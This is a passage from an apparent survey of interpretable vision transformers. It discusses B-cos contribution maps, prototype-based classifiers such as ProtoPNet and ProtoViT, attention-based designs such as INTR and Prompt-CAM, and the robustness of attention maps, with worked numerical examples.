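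*SIC* (2025), a paper on similarity-based image classification, formally defends B-cos maps by arguing that their contributions satisfy six axioms from the paper that introduced integrated gradients. It also holds the matrix W(x) fixed while explaining a particular image. This makes the model linear, so the output's composition and its dependence on the image agree automatically. The argument cannot show that they agree when the image changes.

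### What alignment adds

Exactness alone is easy to achieve. Wang and colleagues note that complex networks in general can be written as W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) collects the constants. For any function, giving each input xᵢ the fraction xᵢ²/‖x‖² of the output produces an exact sum. For the input (3, 4) and the output 1.8, the contributions are about 0.65 and 1.15. Most of the credit goes to the second input, even though its weight is zero, and any other model with the same output for this input would get the same contributions.

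B-cos contributions are better than this because they come from the matrices the network actually applies. But the noisy maps of ReLU networks also come from the matrices those networks apply, so Böhle and colleagues base their argument on alignment and write that an exact summary "need not be interpretable".

Alignment can also bring the contributions closer to what the output depends on. The unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) is perfectly aligned with the input (3, 4), and its output of 5 splits into contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. At B = 2, removing the first input lowers the output by 2.44, and removing the second lowers it by 3.92. Both drops are larger than the contributions because removing either input also reduces the alignment. Still, the contributions have the same signs as the drops and rank the inputs in the same order.

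This argument doesn't apply to the attention weights. Both B-cos designs compute queries and keys with ordinary linear layers, and the softmax makes tokens compete no matter how well the other weights align. The two-token example would give the same result even if perfectly aligned units had produced the values 4 and 8. However, Böhle and colleagues found that their maps ranked pixels better than post hoc methods did in deletion tests, so composition can be a useful guide to dependence in trained transformers, though it isn't guaranteed to be.

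Each explanation covers a single image and does not directly show which features the model relies on across a dataset. The model computes a new matrix for every image, so even after a hundred maps centred on birds, it could rely on a branch in the next photograph. Böhle and colleagues warn that explanations that seem meaningful for individual images could create a "false sense of security", and say they can offer no formal guarantees about unseen images. They suggest combining the maps with methods that study a model across many images.

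Groß and colleagues repeat the warning for a different reason, because a good explanation may make people trust a model that is still too inaccurate to use safely. Editing a region of a particular image and running the model again directly tests whether the decision depends on that region. The contribution map can suggest which regions to edit, but a region with little or no contribution may still affect the decision.

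### Positive evidence from the edges

Some B-cos networks drew positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image. Their maps were exact, but each explained only one logit, and the choice of class depends on how the logits compare.

Suppose there are three classes. The edge adds 6 to every logit, and the object adds 1 to the correct class and subtracts 5 from each of the others. The map for the correct class is then mostly edge, although the edge does nothing to separate the classes. Böhle and colleagues tested this account with a mean-corrected explanation, which subtracts the average of all the classes' maps:

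$$s'_c(x) = \Bigl([W(x)]_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}[W(x)]_j\Bigr)\odot x$$

In the three-class example, the correction removes the edge and leaves the object:

| | Edge | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Each wrong class | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Average over the three classes | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Correct class after correction | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When the researchers applied the correction to a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the bright edges disappeared and the maps became specific to the objects. This supports their explanation that the network was adding about the same amount to every class.

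Both maps are exact. The original explains the logit, which matters if the user relies on the probability of each class separately. The corrected one explains how far the logit is above the average, which is more relevant to why the network chose this class. For images on which a network was unsure, Böhle and colleagues also subtracted one of the two most likely classes' maps from the other to show which parts of the image favoured each class.

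They preferred to fix the edge problem by retraining the network with the 1/C targets for wrong classes. They showed that this works on a ResNet-18, not a transformer. They used the new targets in their ImageNet experiments generally, so it is unclear whether B-cos transformers would develop the same edge bias without those targets.

### Grid patterns in the map

B-cos maps can also contain regular grids that correspond to nothing in the picture. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) traces these grids to the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Many layers keep only every second position, so a row of values that alternates between 1 and 0 becomes all ones or all zeros, depending on where the sampling starts. This distortion, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern, is called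 aliasing.

In a B-cos network, aliasing affects both the weighted sums and the cosine factors, so it becomes part of W(x) and appears as a grid in the contribution map. The grid accurately reflects the network's computation, even though a radiologist would find it distracting. Blurring the map would hide the grid without changing the network.

Arya and colleagues instead changed how the network downsamples. One version used BlurPool, which blurs the features before discarding positions. The other used ASAP, which converts the features into spatial frequencies and removes those too fine for the smaller grid to represent. Both made the maps visibly cleaner, but the measured results were mixed.

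The researchers tested a B-cos ResNet-50 over 15 training runs on a pneumonia dataset in which boxes mark the affected areas. They kept the pixels scoring at least half the map's maximum and compared them with the boxes. The overlap, as a share of the area covered by either, rose from 4.7% to 10.6% with BlurPool and 9.6% with ASAP. But the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% and 21.1%, respectively, possibly because smoother maps have larger bright areas, which can increase the overlap even as more of the evidence falls outside the boxes. Both measures improved with a larger network, ConvNeXt-base.

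The repair can also worsen the diagnosis. On a second dataset, with 14 kinds of chest abnormality, the ResNet-50's mean average precision (a summary of how well it ranks images for each finding) fell from 53.5% to 47.8% with BlurPool and 47.6% with ASAP. Filtering may have removed fine detail that the network was using.

Arya and colleagues tested anti-aliasing only in convolutional networks and left its effect in vision transformers as an open question. The question is reasonable because cutting an image into patches also shrinks it in one large step. Böhle and colleagues saw grid patterns in their ResNet maps, while their ViT maps were mainly sparser. However, Wróbel and colleagues found grid-like patterns in ordinary ViTs that they attribute to the patch layer and to attention.

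Averaging the matrix over slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image reduces these patterns without changing the model. But the averaged matrix is not the one the network applied to the original image, so its contributions may not add up to the network's logit for that image.

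## How do prototype-based vision transformers decide?

A prototype-based classifier compares every image with the same learned prototypes, whereas a B-cos network derives a new matrix from each image. A user can therefore inspect all the prototypes before the model classifies anything. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the prototypes. An explanation might be that this bird's head resembles the head in a particular training photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker.

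*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the scheme with ProtoPNet, a convolutional network of the kind Rudin recommends for vision. The transformer versions keep its overall structure but change how they learn prototypes, match them to the image or add up the scores, and these changes affect what the explanation means.

### From distances to logits

ProtoPNet turns a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. It has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB, and each prototype has as many entries as a feature vector. For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to the feature vector at each of the 49 locations and converts it into a similarity:

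$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, 0.01 gives 4.6, 0.1 gives 2.4 and 1 gives 0.7. The network keeps only the highest similarity over the 49 locations, so each prototype has one score and one place in the image. A final linear layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these scores.

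Suppose a model has two classes, cardinal and summer tanager, with three prototypes each, and receives a photograph of a cardinal:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's beak | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Cardinal's crest | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Cardinal's wing | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tanager's beak | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tanager's head | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tanager's wing | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The similarities add up to 7.7 for the cardinal and 3.8 for the tanager. ProtoPNet starts training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The cardinal's logit is 7.7 − 0.5 × 3.8 = 5.8 and the tanager's is about −0.1, which gives the cardinal a probability of 99.7%. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning such as "it is a cardinal because it is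 not a tanager". With those weights at zero, the logits are 7.7 and 3.8, and the cardinal's probability is 98%.

This scoresheet accounts for the whole logit, since the weighted similarities add up to it exactly. But it divides the logit among prototypes, not pixels, and it doesn't explain why the network gave two patches similar vectors. Each prototype is also always matched to some location, even if the match is poor, so the explanation will point to a "tanager's beak" somewhere on the cardinal, and only the low similarity will show that the match is bad.

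### Tying prototypes to training images

A prototype starts as a vector that training can move anywhere. In ProtoPNet's loss, a cluster term pulls the features of at least one location in every training image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and a separation term pushes the features of all locations away from the prototypes of other classes.

Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. The prototype is now exactly what the network computes for one location in that image, so the user can look at the image to see what the prototype represents. To mark the relevant part, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity.

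Moving the prototypes can change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction won't change if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest logits are far enough apart. For m prototypes per class, the theorem requires a gap of more than 2m log 2. This threshold is 4.2 in the cardinal example, but the gap without negative weights is only 3.9. With ten prototypes per class, the threshold is 13.9. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing why projection needs good clustering than for guaranteeing predictions on particular images.

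### The distraction problem

A ViT seems well suited to this scheme because its patch tokens already form a grid. In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried removing the class token and passing the patch tokens directly to ProtoPNet's prototype layer. The prototypes often matched the background best, and their similarity maps had spots scattered across the image, which the researchers called the "distraction" problem.

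One study traces misplaced explanations to self-attention, which makes the tokens of an image resemble one another. The average similarity between pairs of locations in an image was much higher in a ViT than in a convolutional network. Because the model uses only the location most similar to a prototype, a small difference can change which location it uses. If the beak token is at a squared distance of 0.010 from a prototype and a grass token is at 0.009, their similarities are 4.6 and 4.7. Using the grass token instead of the beak token barely changes the logit, but it moves the explanation from the bird to the grass.

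Poor explanations may not show up in a model's accuracy. On CUB, the ProtoPNet built on the smallest ViT in the comparison gave poor explanations but was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ViT.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem when they built a ProtoPNet on DINOv2 in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. This could be partly because DINOv2 has outlier tokens, which store information about the whole image in patches of plain background, but neither team tested that explanation.

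A map that highlights the background can also accurately show what the model uses. Xue and colleagues found that two other prototype models used patches of lawn to recognise two breeds of dog, because people often photograph dogs on grass. If the model relies on the grass itself, the map is faithful but the model has learned a bad rule, whereas if the grass token contains information about the dog, the map is misleading. Removing the background from the explanation would hide both problems, so a repair should also change what the model uses.

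### Masking the background

ProtoPFormer has two branches. The global branch compares the class token with global prototypes, and the local branch compares patch tokens with local prototypes. On CUB, each branch has ten prototypes per class. The branches compute separate logits, and the model takes a weighted sum of the two.

Global and local prototypes can correct each other. For one photograph of an indigo bunting, the global prototypes gave a slightly higher score to the boat-tailed grackle, but the local prototypes matched the bunting's blue head and belly and its black feet, and the combined prediction was correct.

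To deal with the background, ProtoPFormer uses attention rollout to estimate how much each patch token has influenced the class token by the second-to-last block. On CUB it keeps the 81 highest-ranked of the 196 tokens. In the last block the other tokens can no longer pass on information, and the prototype layer ignores them.

Removing the low-ranked tokens changes the model's computation as well as its heatmap. But the tokens have already exchanged information in all the earlier blocks, so a token on the bird may still carry information about the lawn. The ranking also measures a token's influence on the class token, not whether it belongs to the object, so grass tokens could be kept if the model relies heavily on grass.

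Two loss terms then shape the similarity maps of the local prototypes. For each map, the model computes the average position μ, weighted by similarity, and the spread around it. One term penalises a large spread, which discourages maps with separate spots on the head and the tail. The other pushes apart the centres of prototypes i and j of the same class:

$$\max\left(t - \|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2,\ 0\right)$$

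Xue and colleagues set t to 2. With positions measured in grid cells, two centres in adjacent cells get a penalty of 1, and two centres one diagonal step apart get none. The term therefore stops prototypes from centring on the same spot, but two of them can still fall on the same wing.

ProtoPFormer leaves out projection because it lowered accuracy with ViT backbones (the networks that supply the features) and because the prototypes are meant to summarise the whole training set. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* that a prototype without projection is an arbitrary vector. A user can look up the nearest training patch, but nothing limits how far that patch is from the prototype. Global prototypes are even harder to picture because the class token has no location in the image.

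Ma and colleagues suspect that projection hurt because the prototypes were too far from any real patch. This is plausible, since ProtoPFormer also drops the cluster cost, the part of ProtoPNet's loss that keeps prototypes close to patches.

### Prototypes made of several patches

Ma and colleagues' own model, ProtoViT, restores projection and builds each prototype from up to four smaller vectors called sub-prototypes. The limit is four because four cells of a ViT's 14 × 14 grid cover the same area as one cell of ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid. The sub-prototypes don't have to form a square, so a prototype can follow the shape of a tail or a leg.

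ProtoViT first subtracts the class token from every patch token, to emphasise what is distinctive about each patch. In the researchers' tests, this raised accuracy by about one percentage point and widened the gap between similarities to the right class and to the wrong ones. The subtraction also puts information about the whole image into every local comparison, which is odd for a model that explains its decisions by parts. The researchers found that it made the matched locations less stable.

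The model then matches sub-prototypes to tokens by cosine similarity, using a greedy algorithm:

1. It finds the sub-prototype and token with the highest similarity anywhere in the image and pairs them.
2. It removes both, so that no later pair can use them.
3. It looks for the next-best pair among the tokens next to the one it has just matched, including diagonal neighbours.
4. It repeats the last two steps until every sub-prototype has a token.

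Because each token only has to touch the previous one, the four can form a block or a line.

A greedy match isn't always the best match overall. Suppose there are two sub-prototypes and two adjacent tokens with these similarities:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-prototype A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sub-prototype B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The algorithm pairs A with token 1, which leaves token 2 for B, for a total of 1.20. The other arrangement would give 1.65. The explanation still correctly shows the pairs the model used, but a low score may mean that the algorithm missed a better arrangement.

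The adjacency rule affects what the prototypes mean more than it affects accuracy. Without it, accuracy was about the same or slightly higher, but one prototype matched a least tern's beak in one place and its thin feet in another. A prototype for the red feet of a pigeon guillemot also included their reflection in the water.

Neighbouring patches can still show different things, such as a wing and a belly. ProtoViT therefore adds a coherence loss, which averages the following quantity over all prototypes:

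$$\max_{k \neq s}\ \bigl(1-\cos(p^k,p^s)\bigr)\, I_k\, I_s$$

Here pᵏ and pˢ are two sub-prototypes of the same prototype, and I is close to 1 for a sub-prototype in use and close to 0 for one the model has dropped. The loss penalises the least similar pair. In a model trained without this loss, one prototype for the myrtle warbler mixed the wing with the belly.

Some features, such as a beak, need fewer than four patches. After the main training, ProtoViT freezes everything except the switches I and trains them on the classification loss plus a weak coherence loss. Dropping an unusual sub-prototype lowers the coherence loss, while the classification loss favours keeping the useful ones. The coherence loss has to be weak at this stage because the easiest way to eliminate it would be to drop nearly everything. The model then rounds each switch to 0 or 1 and computes the prototype's score as

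$$\frac{4}{\sum_k I_k}\sum_{k=1}^{4} I_k \cos(z_k,p^k)$$

where zₖ is the token matched to sub-prototype k. If two sub-prototypes remain, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. The rescaling prevents small prototypes from losing influence just because they have fewer pieces.

The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest matching group of tokens from a training image. This should move the prototypes only a little, because ProtoViT's main training includes versions of the cluster and separation losses. The final step retrains the last layer, with a penalty on weights that connect prototypes to classes other than their own, as in ProtoPNet.

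### What the user sees

ProtoViT explains its decision with a scoresheet for each of the most likely classes. The scoresheet shows the matched patches, boxed, in the new photograph and in the prototype's training photograph, along with the similarity between them. For a photograph of a barn swallow, the user can compare the evidence for that species with that for the runner-up, the tree swallow.

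The boxes don't need to be enlarged because each token has its own square of the image. They are therefore sharper than ProtoPNet's, but a token can still contain information from outside its square. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and Tomczyk and colleagues respond to it by encoding parts in isolation.

The scoresheets can help explain mistakes. ProtoViT classified one test photograph labelled "summer tanager" as a scarlet tanager. The bird had black wings, which summer tanagers don't have, and the researchers concluded that the dataset's label was wrong. In another case, the model mistook one gull species for another that looks very similar, and the two species were the leading candidates on its scoresheet.

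Ma and colleagues also asked ten people with some background in machine learning to rate explanations of ten bird photographs. Each score, from 1 to 16, was a person's rating of how well they understood the model's reasoning multiplied by their confidence. ProtoViT averaged 13.42, and two older prototype models averaged 8.67 or less. Many participants said ProtoPNet's boxes were too broad to show which part the model was using. The study was small, and it measured how plausible people found the explanations rather than whether the explanations matched how the model decides.

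### When several prototypes find the same wing

ProtoPNet's loss doesn't prevent prototypes of the same class from learning the same part. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, three of the four most active prototypes overlapped near a bird's wing. The sum then includes much the same evidence three times, and three rows of the scoresheet give the user almost the same information.

Zhu and colleagues address this by changing where prototypes come from. They use a frozen transformer backbone, either DINOv2 or its predecessor DINO, and remove background tokens. They then assign each remaining patch token from a class's images to one of that class's prototypes. The assignment maximizes the total similarity between tokens and their prototypes while giving each prototype about the same number of tokens. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its tokens.

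Giving each prototype an equal share of the patches prevents one prototype from being assigned all of them. Without the two rules, the clusters were so poor that accuracy on CUB was only 9%. But parts differ in size. A wing covers many more patches than an eye, so one prototype may have to combine several small parts, or two prototypes may have to share a wing.

ProtoPNet trains its features and prototypes together, while Zhu and colleagues fix the prototypes and then adapt the features to them. They insert a new transformer block, which at first passes its input through unchanged, and train only that block and the weights on the prototypes. An extra loss pulls each patch token towards its assigned prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same class. To classify an image, the model takes the highest similarity for each prototype, as in ProtoPNet, and scores each class by a weighted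 average over that class's prototypes.

The resulting prototypes are averages, so usually no training patch matches one exactly. The model can show the nearest patch as an illustration, but this ties the prototype to the training data less closely than ProtoPNet's projection, which replaces each prototype with the vector of a training patch. *ProtoSSL* (2026) applies self-supervised pretraining to prototype models that still use projection.

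Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, instead compare each prototype of a class with different features. Their backbone is a convolutional network, not a transformer, with a ten-head self-attention layer on top. Each class has ten prototypes, one per head, and the model compares each prototype only with the output of its own head. Two prototypes of the same class therefore can't match the same vector.

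Two heads can still match the same part, such as the wings, so Lin and Wright add a loss that rewards each head for matching its own prototypes better than those of other heads. A second loss uses masks of the birds to penalise a prototype when too much of its activation falls on the background. Allowing some background worked better than allowing almost none, perhaps because useful features lie at the edge of the bird. The added self-attention also mixes information between locations, which brings part of the ViT's problem into a convolutional network. Lin and Wright didn't test the design on a ViT.

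### A shared vocabulary on a frozen backbone

All the prototypes so far belong to particular classes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a codebook of prototypes that all classes share. It works with convolutional networks and transformers and leaves the backbone frozen. In the first stage, it assigns each feature vector to the most similar prototype and moves each prototype towards the vectors assigned to it, without using class labels. The codebook usually has about ten times as many prototypes as there are classes.

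The second stage learns how the codes relate to the classes. At each location z, the codes compete through a softmax:

$$p_m = \frac{\exp(\alpha\cos(z,c_m))}{\sum_{m'}\exp(\alpha\cos(z,c_{m'}))}$$

where cₘ is code m and α sets how sharp the competition is. The model takes the maximum of pₘ over all locations, then multiplies these scores by class weights that can't be negative. A code can therefore support a class but never lower its logit directly.

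A high score in ProtoPNet means that a patch is close to a prototype, but the softmax in ProtoQuant makes a high score mean that the patch is closer to one code than to the others. With two codes and α = 20, cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 give the better code a score of 0.88. Similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same score, although neither code is a good match. A user looking at the nearest training patches could easily take a high ProtoQuant score to mean that the patch is close to the code.

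Sharing codes also makes explanations more general, and possibly longer. One code that supported "daisy" on ImageNet had close matches in training images of several classes. On CUB, limiting each class to ten codes lowered the accuracy of a convolutional version by about 20 points, though fine-tuning afterward recovered most of the loss. Without that fine-tuning, the ten strongest rows of a scoresheet would omit much of the evidence the model needs to classify accurately.

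*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) does not use a scoresheet. Its main backbone is a frozen DINOv2 transformer with registers. DisParQ combines features from several of the backbone's blocks, enlarges the feature grid, and compares every location with 1,024 prototypes, called concepts. It selects the 16 concepts with the highest average response for the image, then assigns each location to exactly one of them, producing a map of non-overlapping regions.

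A concept such as "wheel" doesn't specify the kind of wheel. DisParQ therefore averages the features in each region, scales this average and the concept's prototype to the same length, and subtracts the prototype. It stores the difference as a code, called an attribute, from a list specific to that concept. A small transformer, the decoder, receives only the concepts, their positions and their attributes, and learns to reconstruct the backbone's summary of the whole image. This training uses no class labels. A separate linear classifier then predicts the class from the reconstructed summary.

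Removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so an explanation that only names the concepts would omit important information. Because the backbone has already mixed its tokens, the attribute of a wheel could also contain information about the rest of the car.

The decoder also mixes the concepts through self-attention, so the logit is no longer a sum of one score per prototype. To explain a prediction, Pardyl and colleagues remove a concept, run the decoder again and record how much the logit falls. The four largest falls made up between 56% and 100% of the total. Unlike ProtoPNet's scoresheet, this directly tests how much the prediction depends on each concept, but the falls need not add up to the logit. If a wheel and a headlight are each enough to identify a car, removing either one alone might barely change the logit, even though removing both would change the prediction.

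## Can attention itself serve as the explanation?

Every vision transformer computes attention weights, and drawing them would be the simplest built-in explanation, but in a standard ViT the resulting map can't show why one class scored higher than another. All the logits come from the same class token, so the cardinal and the tanager share one set of attention weights. The prediction may also barely depend on those weights, as in the earlier experiments on language tasks. INTR, Prompt-CAM and ConceptTransformer each change the classifier so that the class scores must depend on an attention map.

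### One query per class

Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, introduced INTR, which gives each class its own learned query vector. A network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. Each class's query attends to this grid and produces a weighted average of the values there. An ordinary classifier would score the classes with a different weight vector for each one, but INTR uses a single shared vector w. For one attention head, and leaving out some of the surrounding layers, the logit for class c is

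$$w^T z_c = \sum_n \alpha_{cn}\, s_n, \qquad s_n = w^T V x_n$$

Here xₙ is the feature vector at location n, V is a learned matrix and αcₙ is the attention that the query of class c gives to that location. The score sₙ is the same for every class, so only the attention can separate one class from another. Suppose an image has three locations:

| | Beak | Wing | Grass | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
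| Score s, shared by all classes | 6 | 2 | 0 | |
| Attention of the cardinal's query | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Attention of the tanager's query | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Paul and colleagues argue that INTR should avoid the problem found in language models because two classes would tie if their queries attended identically. They also trained a variant with a separate weight vector for each class. In the example they show, a hummingbird species, the variant's attention maps were less distinct between heads and less consistent between photographs than INTR's.

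Training adjusts the whole network with the usual classification loss and needs no part labels. The main version builds on DETR, an object detector that puts a transformer on top of a convolutional network, though Paul and colleagues also tried ViT encoders. The user sees eight maps for any class, one per attention head in the last layer. For painted buntings, one head usually marked the tail and another the breast.

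The queries also exchange information with one another, so a class's map depends on which other classes it is compared with. When the researchers kept only the queries for two nearly identical butterfly species, the attention moved to small differences in wing pattern that biologists use to tell them apart.

The best evidence that INTR relies on such details comes from edited photographs. Removing the red spots from a red-winged blackbird's wings changed the prediction, and recolouring a Baltimore oriole's belly made INTR classify it as an orchard oriole. In both cases the attention maps changed sharply in the edited area. These edits directly test whether the prediction depends on a feature, but the researchers show only a few, all on features that bird guides already list as distinctive.

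The other results are harder to interpret because they measure plausibility. Seven people listed the attributes they thought the maps captured, and an attribute counted if more than half of them named it. INTR scored 74.7% and ProtoPFormer 42.2%.

In a deletion test, which removes patches in order of claimed importance and tracks the class score, INTR's maps scored 0.01 and Grad-CAM's 0.31 (lower is better). But for both methods, the class score came from a separate convolutional network, ResNet-50. The test therefore shows that INTR's maps highlight patches ResNet-50 needs, but it doesn't show which patches INTR uses.

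INTR's accuracy on CUB was 71.8%, against 83.8% for a ResNet-50, although it did better than the ResNet on a dataset of fish.

### Prompts for a frozen transformer

*PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, applies the shared vector to pretrained ViTs such as DINO. It adds one learned vector per class, called a prompt, to the input of the ViT's last block. Each prompt attends to the patch tokens much as the class token does, and the shared vector w scores its output. The method also adds prompts that belong to no class to the earlier blocks, to adapt the features to the new task. Training changes only the prompts and w, leaving the ViT frozen.

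Chowdhury and colleagues explain the shared vector by imagining a standard ViT that has recognised a cardinal so thoroughly that every patch token holds the same "cardinal" vector. Any weighted average of these tokens is that same vector, so the classifier gets the right answer wherever the class token attends, and the attention map is arbitrary. With one shared w, identical tokens would give all the classes the same score, so to separate the classes, the tokens have to differ and the prompts have to attend to them differently.

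With the main backbone, the user gets 12 maps per class. To find which ones matter, the researchers replace each head's attention in turn with equal weights for all patches and recompute the class score. They keep the equal weights for the head that matters least, then repeat the process until the prediction is about to change. For most species in CUB, about four heads were critical. Because this procedure changes the model itself, it gives better evidence of what the decision depends on than the brightness of the maps does. However, it tests only whether a head's focus matters, not whether the pixels under the bright spot do.

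The maps can also suggest why the model made a mistake. Prompt-CAM misclassified a grosbeak whose red breast was barely visible, while an ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen features got it right. Chowdhury and colleagues think the linear classifier used body shape and background, and they accept lower accuracy in exchange for a model that has to find local traits. On CUB, accuracy was 6.7 percentage points lower (71.9% against 78.6%). Their explanation fits the examples they show, but Prompt-CAM could also make errors on difficult photographs simply because it is a weaker classifier.

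The supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* (2025) describes the study behind the claim that people can read the maps. Thirty-five participants looked at explanations of four photographs, each of a different species, and ticked the traits they thought each method highlighted. They recognised 60.5% of the traits with Prompt-CAM, and 39.1% and 30.4% with two prototype models. All the methods had classified these photographs correctly, so the study doesn't cover misclassified images, where users may need explanations most.

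Prompt-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM in a deletion test, by 0.09 to 0.16. Here the Grad-CAM maps explained the linear classifier, not Prompt-CAM, so the difference could come from the models as well as the maps.

### What a class's attention map can hide

In the simplified equation, each class score is exactly a sum of token values weighted by the attention shown to the user, which is an advantage over a standard ViT. In the full models, the link between attention and score is less direct. INTR stacks six decoder layers, and both INTR and Prompt-CAM process the weighted average further before scoring it. Prompt-CAM's prompts can also attend to one another, and its last block includes the class token, which carries information about the whole image that a map of patches cannot show.

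The maps also leave out the scores sₙ. In the three-location example, the tanager's map is brightest on the grass, which adds nothing to the tanager's logit. Attention weights add up to 1, so even an absent bird's query must give weight to some locations. Paul and colleagues argue that the winning class's attention must fall on high-scoring locations, since that is how it wins. This is a fair argument for the winning class, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the tanager lost. Multiplying each attention weight by its score would give a more informative map.

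Neither model guarantees that a token carries only its own patch's content. The detour argument rules out tokens that are all the same, but a single token could still describe the whole bird. Suppose the ViT stores a summary of the image in the token for a patch of empty sky, as DINOv2 does with its outlier tokens, and that s is 10 there and 0 everywhere else. The cardinal's query matches the summary and gives that token an attention weight of 0.9, while the tanager's gives it 0.1, so the cardinal scores 9 and the tanager scores 1. The decision depends entirely on attention, but the cardinal's attention map highlights the patch of sky.

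A less obvious case would be more misleading, because when a token on the wing carries evidence from the belly, the resulting map looks sensible. Tomczyk and colleagues count models with class-specific queries and prompts among those that assume a token's evidence comes from its own location, but they tested other kinds of classifiers for leakage. Freezing the backbone doesn't prevent leakage, because the frozen blocks still mix information between patches.

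### Attention over named concepts

INTR and Prompt-CAM leave the user to work out what a bright spot on the wing means. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, have the patches attend to named concepts instead. The designer supplies a list of concepts, such as features of a bird's beak or wings, and the model learns a vector for each. Every patch token then divides its attention among the concepts. Averaging over the patches gives each concept c a score γc, and the logit for class i is

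$$\text{logit}_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\, \beta_{ci}$$

The weights β are the same for every image, so each class's logit is a fixed weighted sum of concept scores, much like ProtoPNet's but with named concepts in place of prototypes. If a red crest has a score of 0.6 and a black mask 0.4, and their weights for the cardinal are 5 and 2, the cardinal's logit is 3.8. The user can see each concept's score and which patches attended to that concept.

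Names mean little unless the attention matches them, so Rigotti and colleagues supervise it. They train the whole network on the classification loss plus a penalty

$$\lambda\,\|A-H\|_F^2$$

where A holds the attention between every patch and every concept, H holds the attention that annotations call for, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The double bars with the subscript F mean that the penalty adds up the squared differences over all the entries.

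In their simplest experiment, the model labeled handwritten digits as odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts. It labeled one sloppily written 8 as odd, and the concept scores showed that it had attended most to "9", which the digit resembled. With 100 to 500 training images, supervising the attention raised accuracy by around five percentage points. With 7,000 images, accuracy was 99% with or without this supervision.

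Rigotti and colleagues report an 8–9% gain on CUB from training with annotated part locations. The gain shows that expert knowledge can help a classifier, but it requires annotations that INTR and Prompt-CAM don't need. The CUB model also uses the class token to score concepts that describe the whole bird, and these concepts have no location for a map to show.

Rigotti and colleagues call the concept scores "faithful by design" and support this by proving that setting a concept's score to zero always lowers the probability of the class that the concept favours most. The proof covers changes to the score, not to the photograph. Painting out the cardinal's crest would free those patches to attend to other concepts. If all their attention went to the black mask, the logit would fall from 3.8 to 2, whereas setting only the crest's score to zero would lower it to 0.8. If their attention went instead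 to a concept weighted more heavily than the crest, the logit would rise. B-cos maps have the same gap between composition and dependence.

Supervision makes the maps plausible, but it can't show how the network found the crest. A network could recognise the species from the whole image and then place its attention for "red crest" where cardinals usually have one, and the penalty would be just as low. Tomczyk and colleagues point to similar earlier findings in concept bottleneck models, which also pass their predictions through named concepts. The concept representations in those models can leak information about the class.

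Later designs change how the model finds concepts. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) extracts them from the input with a shared memory module, and *ASCENT-ViT* (2025) aims to recognise them at different sizes.

### Stable attention and faithful attention

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can sometimes move the attention map to a different part of the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy that works with existing ViTs in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. Their method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) and passes the result to the ViT. They average the maps from several noisy copies to get the final map. These steps are meant to obscure small differences between images, so that nearly identical images get nearly the same map and prediction.

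Hu and colleagues call the result a Faithful ViT. They define attention as faithful if, for every image within a certain distance of the original, the k highest-ranked positions stay largely the same and the predicted probabilities change little. With k = 10 and a required overlap of 0.8, for instance, at least eight of the top ten patches must remain in the top ten.

Neither condition requires the prediction to depend on those patches. If the ViT keeps its summary of the bird in a token on the sky, and that token stays in the top ten for all nearby images, the attention can satisfy the definition while highlighting the sky. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results and raised much the same objection. They say the definition covers stability and would rather call the model a "robust ViT".

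Kurek and colleagues altered 4,276 images to mislead the model, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. They then compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects. Because the heatmaps came from several post hoc methods as well as from raw attention, the smoothing is better understood as an addition to an explanation method than as a built-in explanation. The table gives the average overlap for the object and the background (1 is perfect) on an ordinary ViT and on DeiT, a ViT trained differently.

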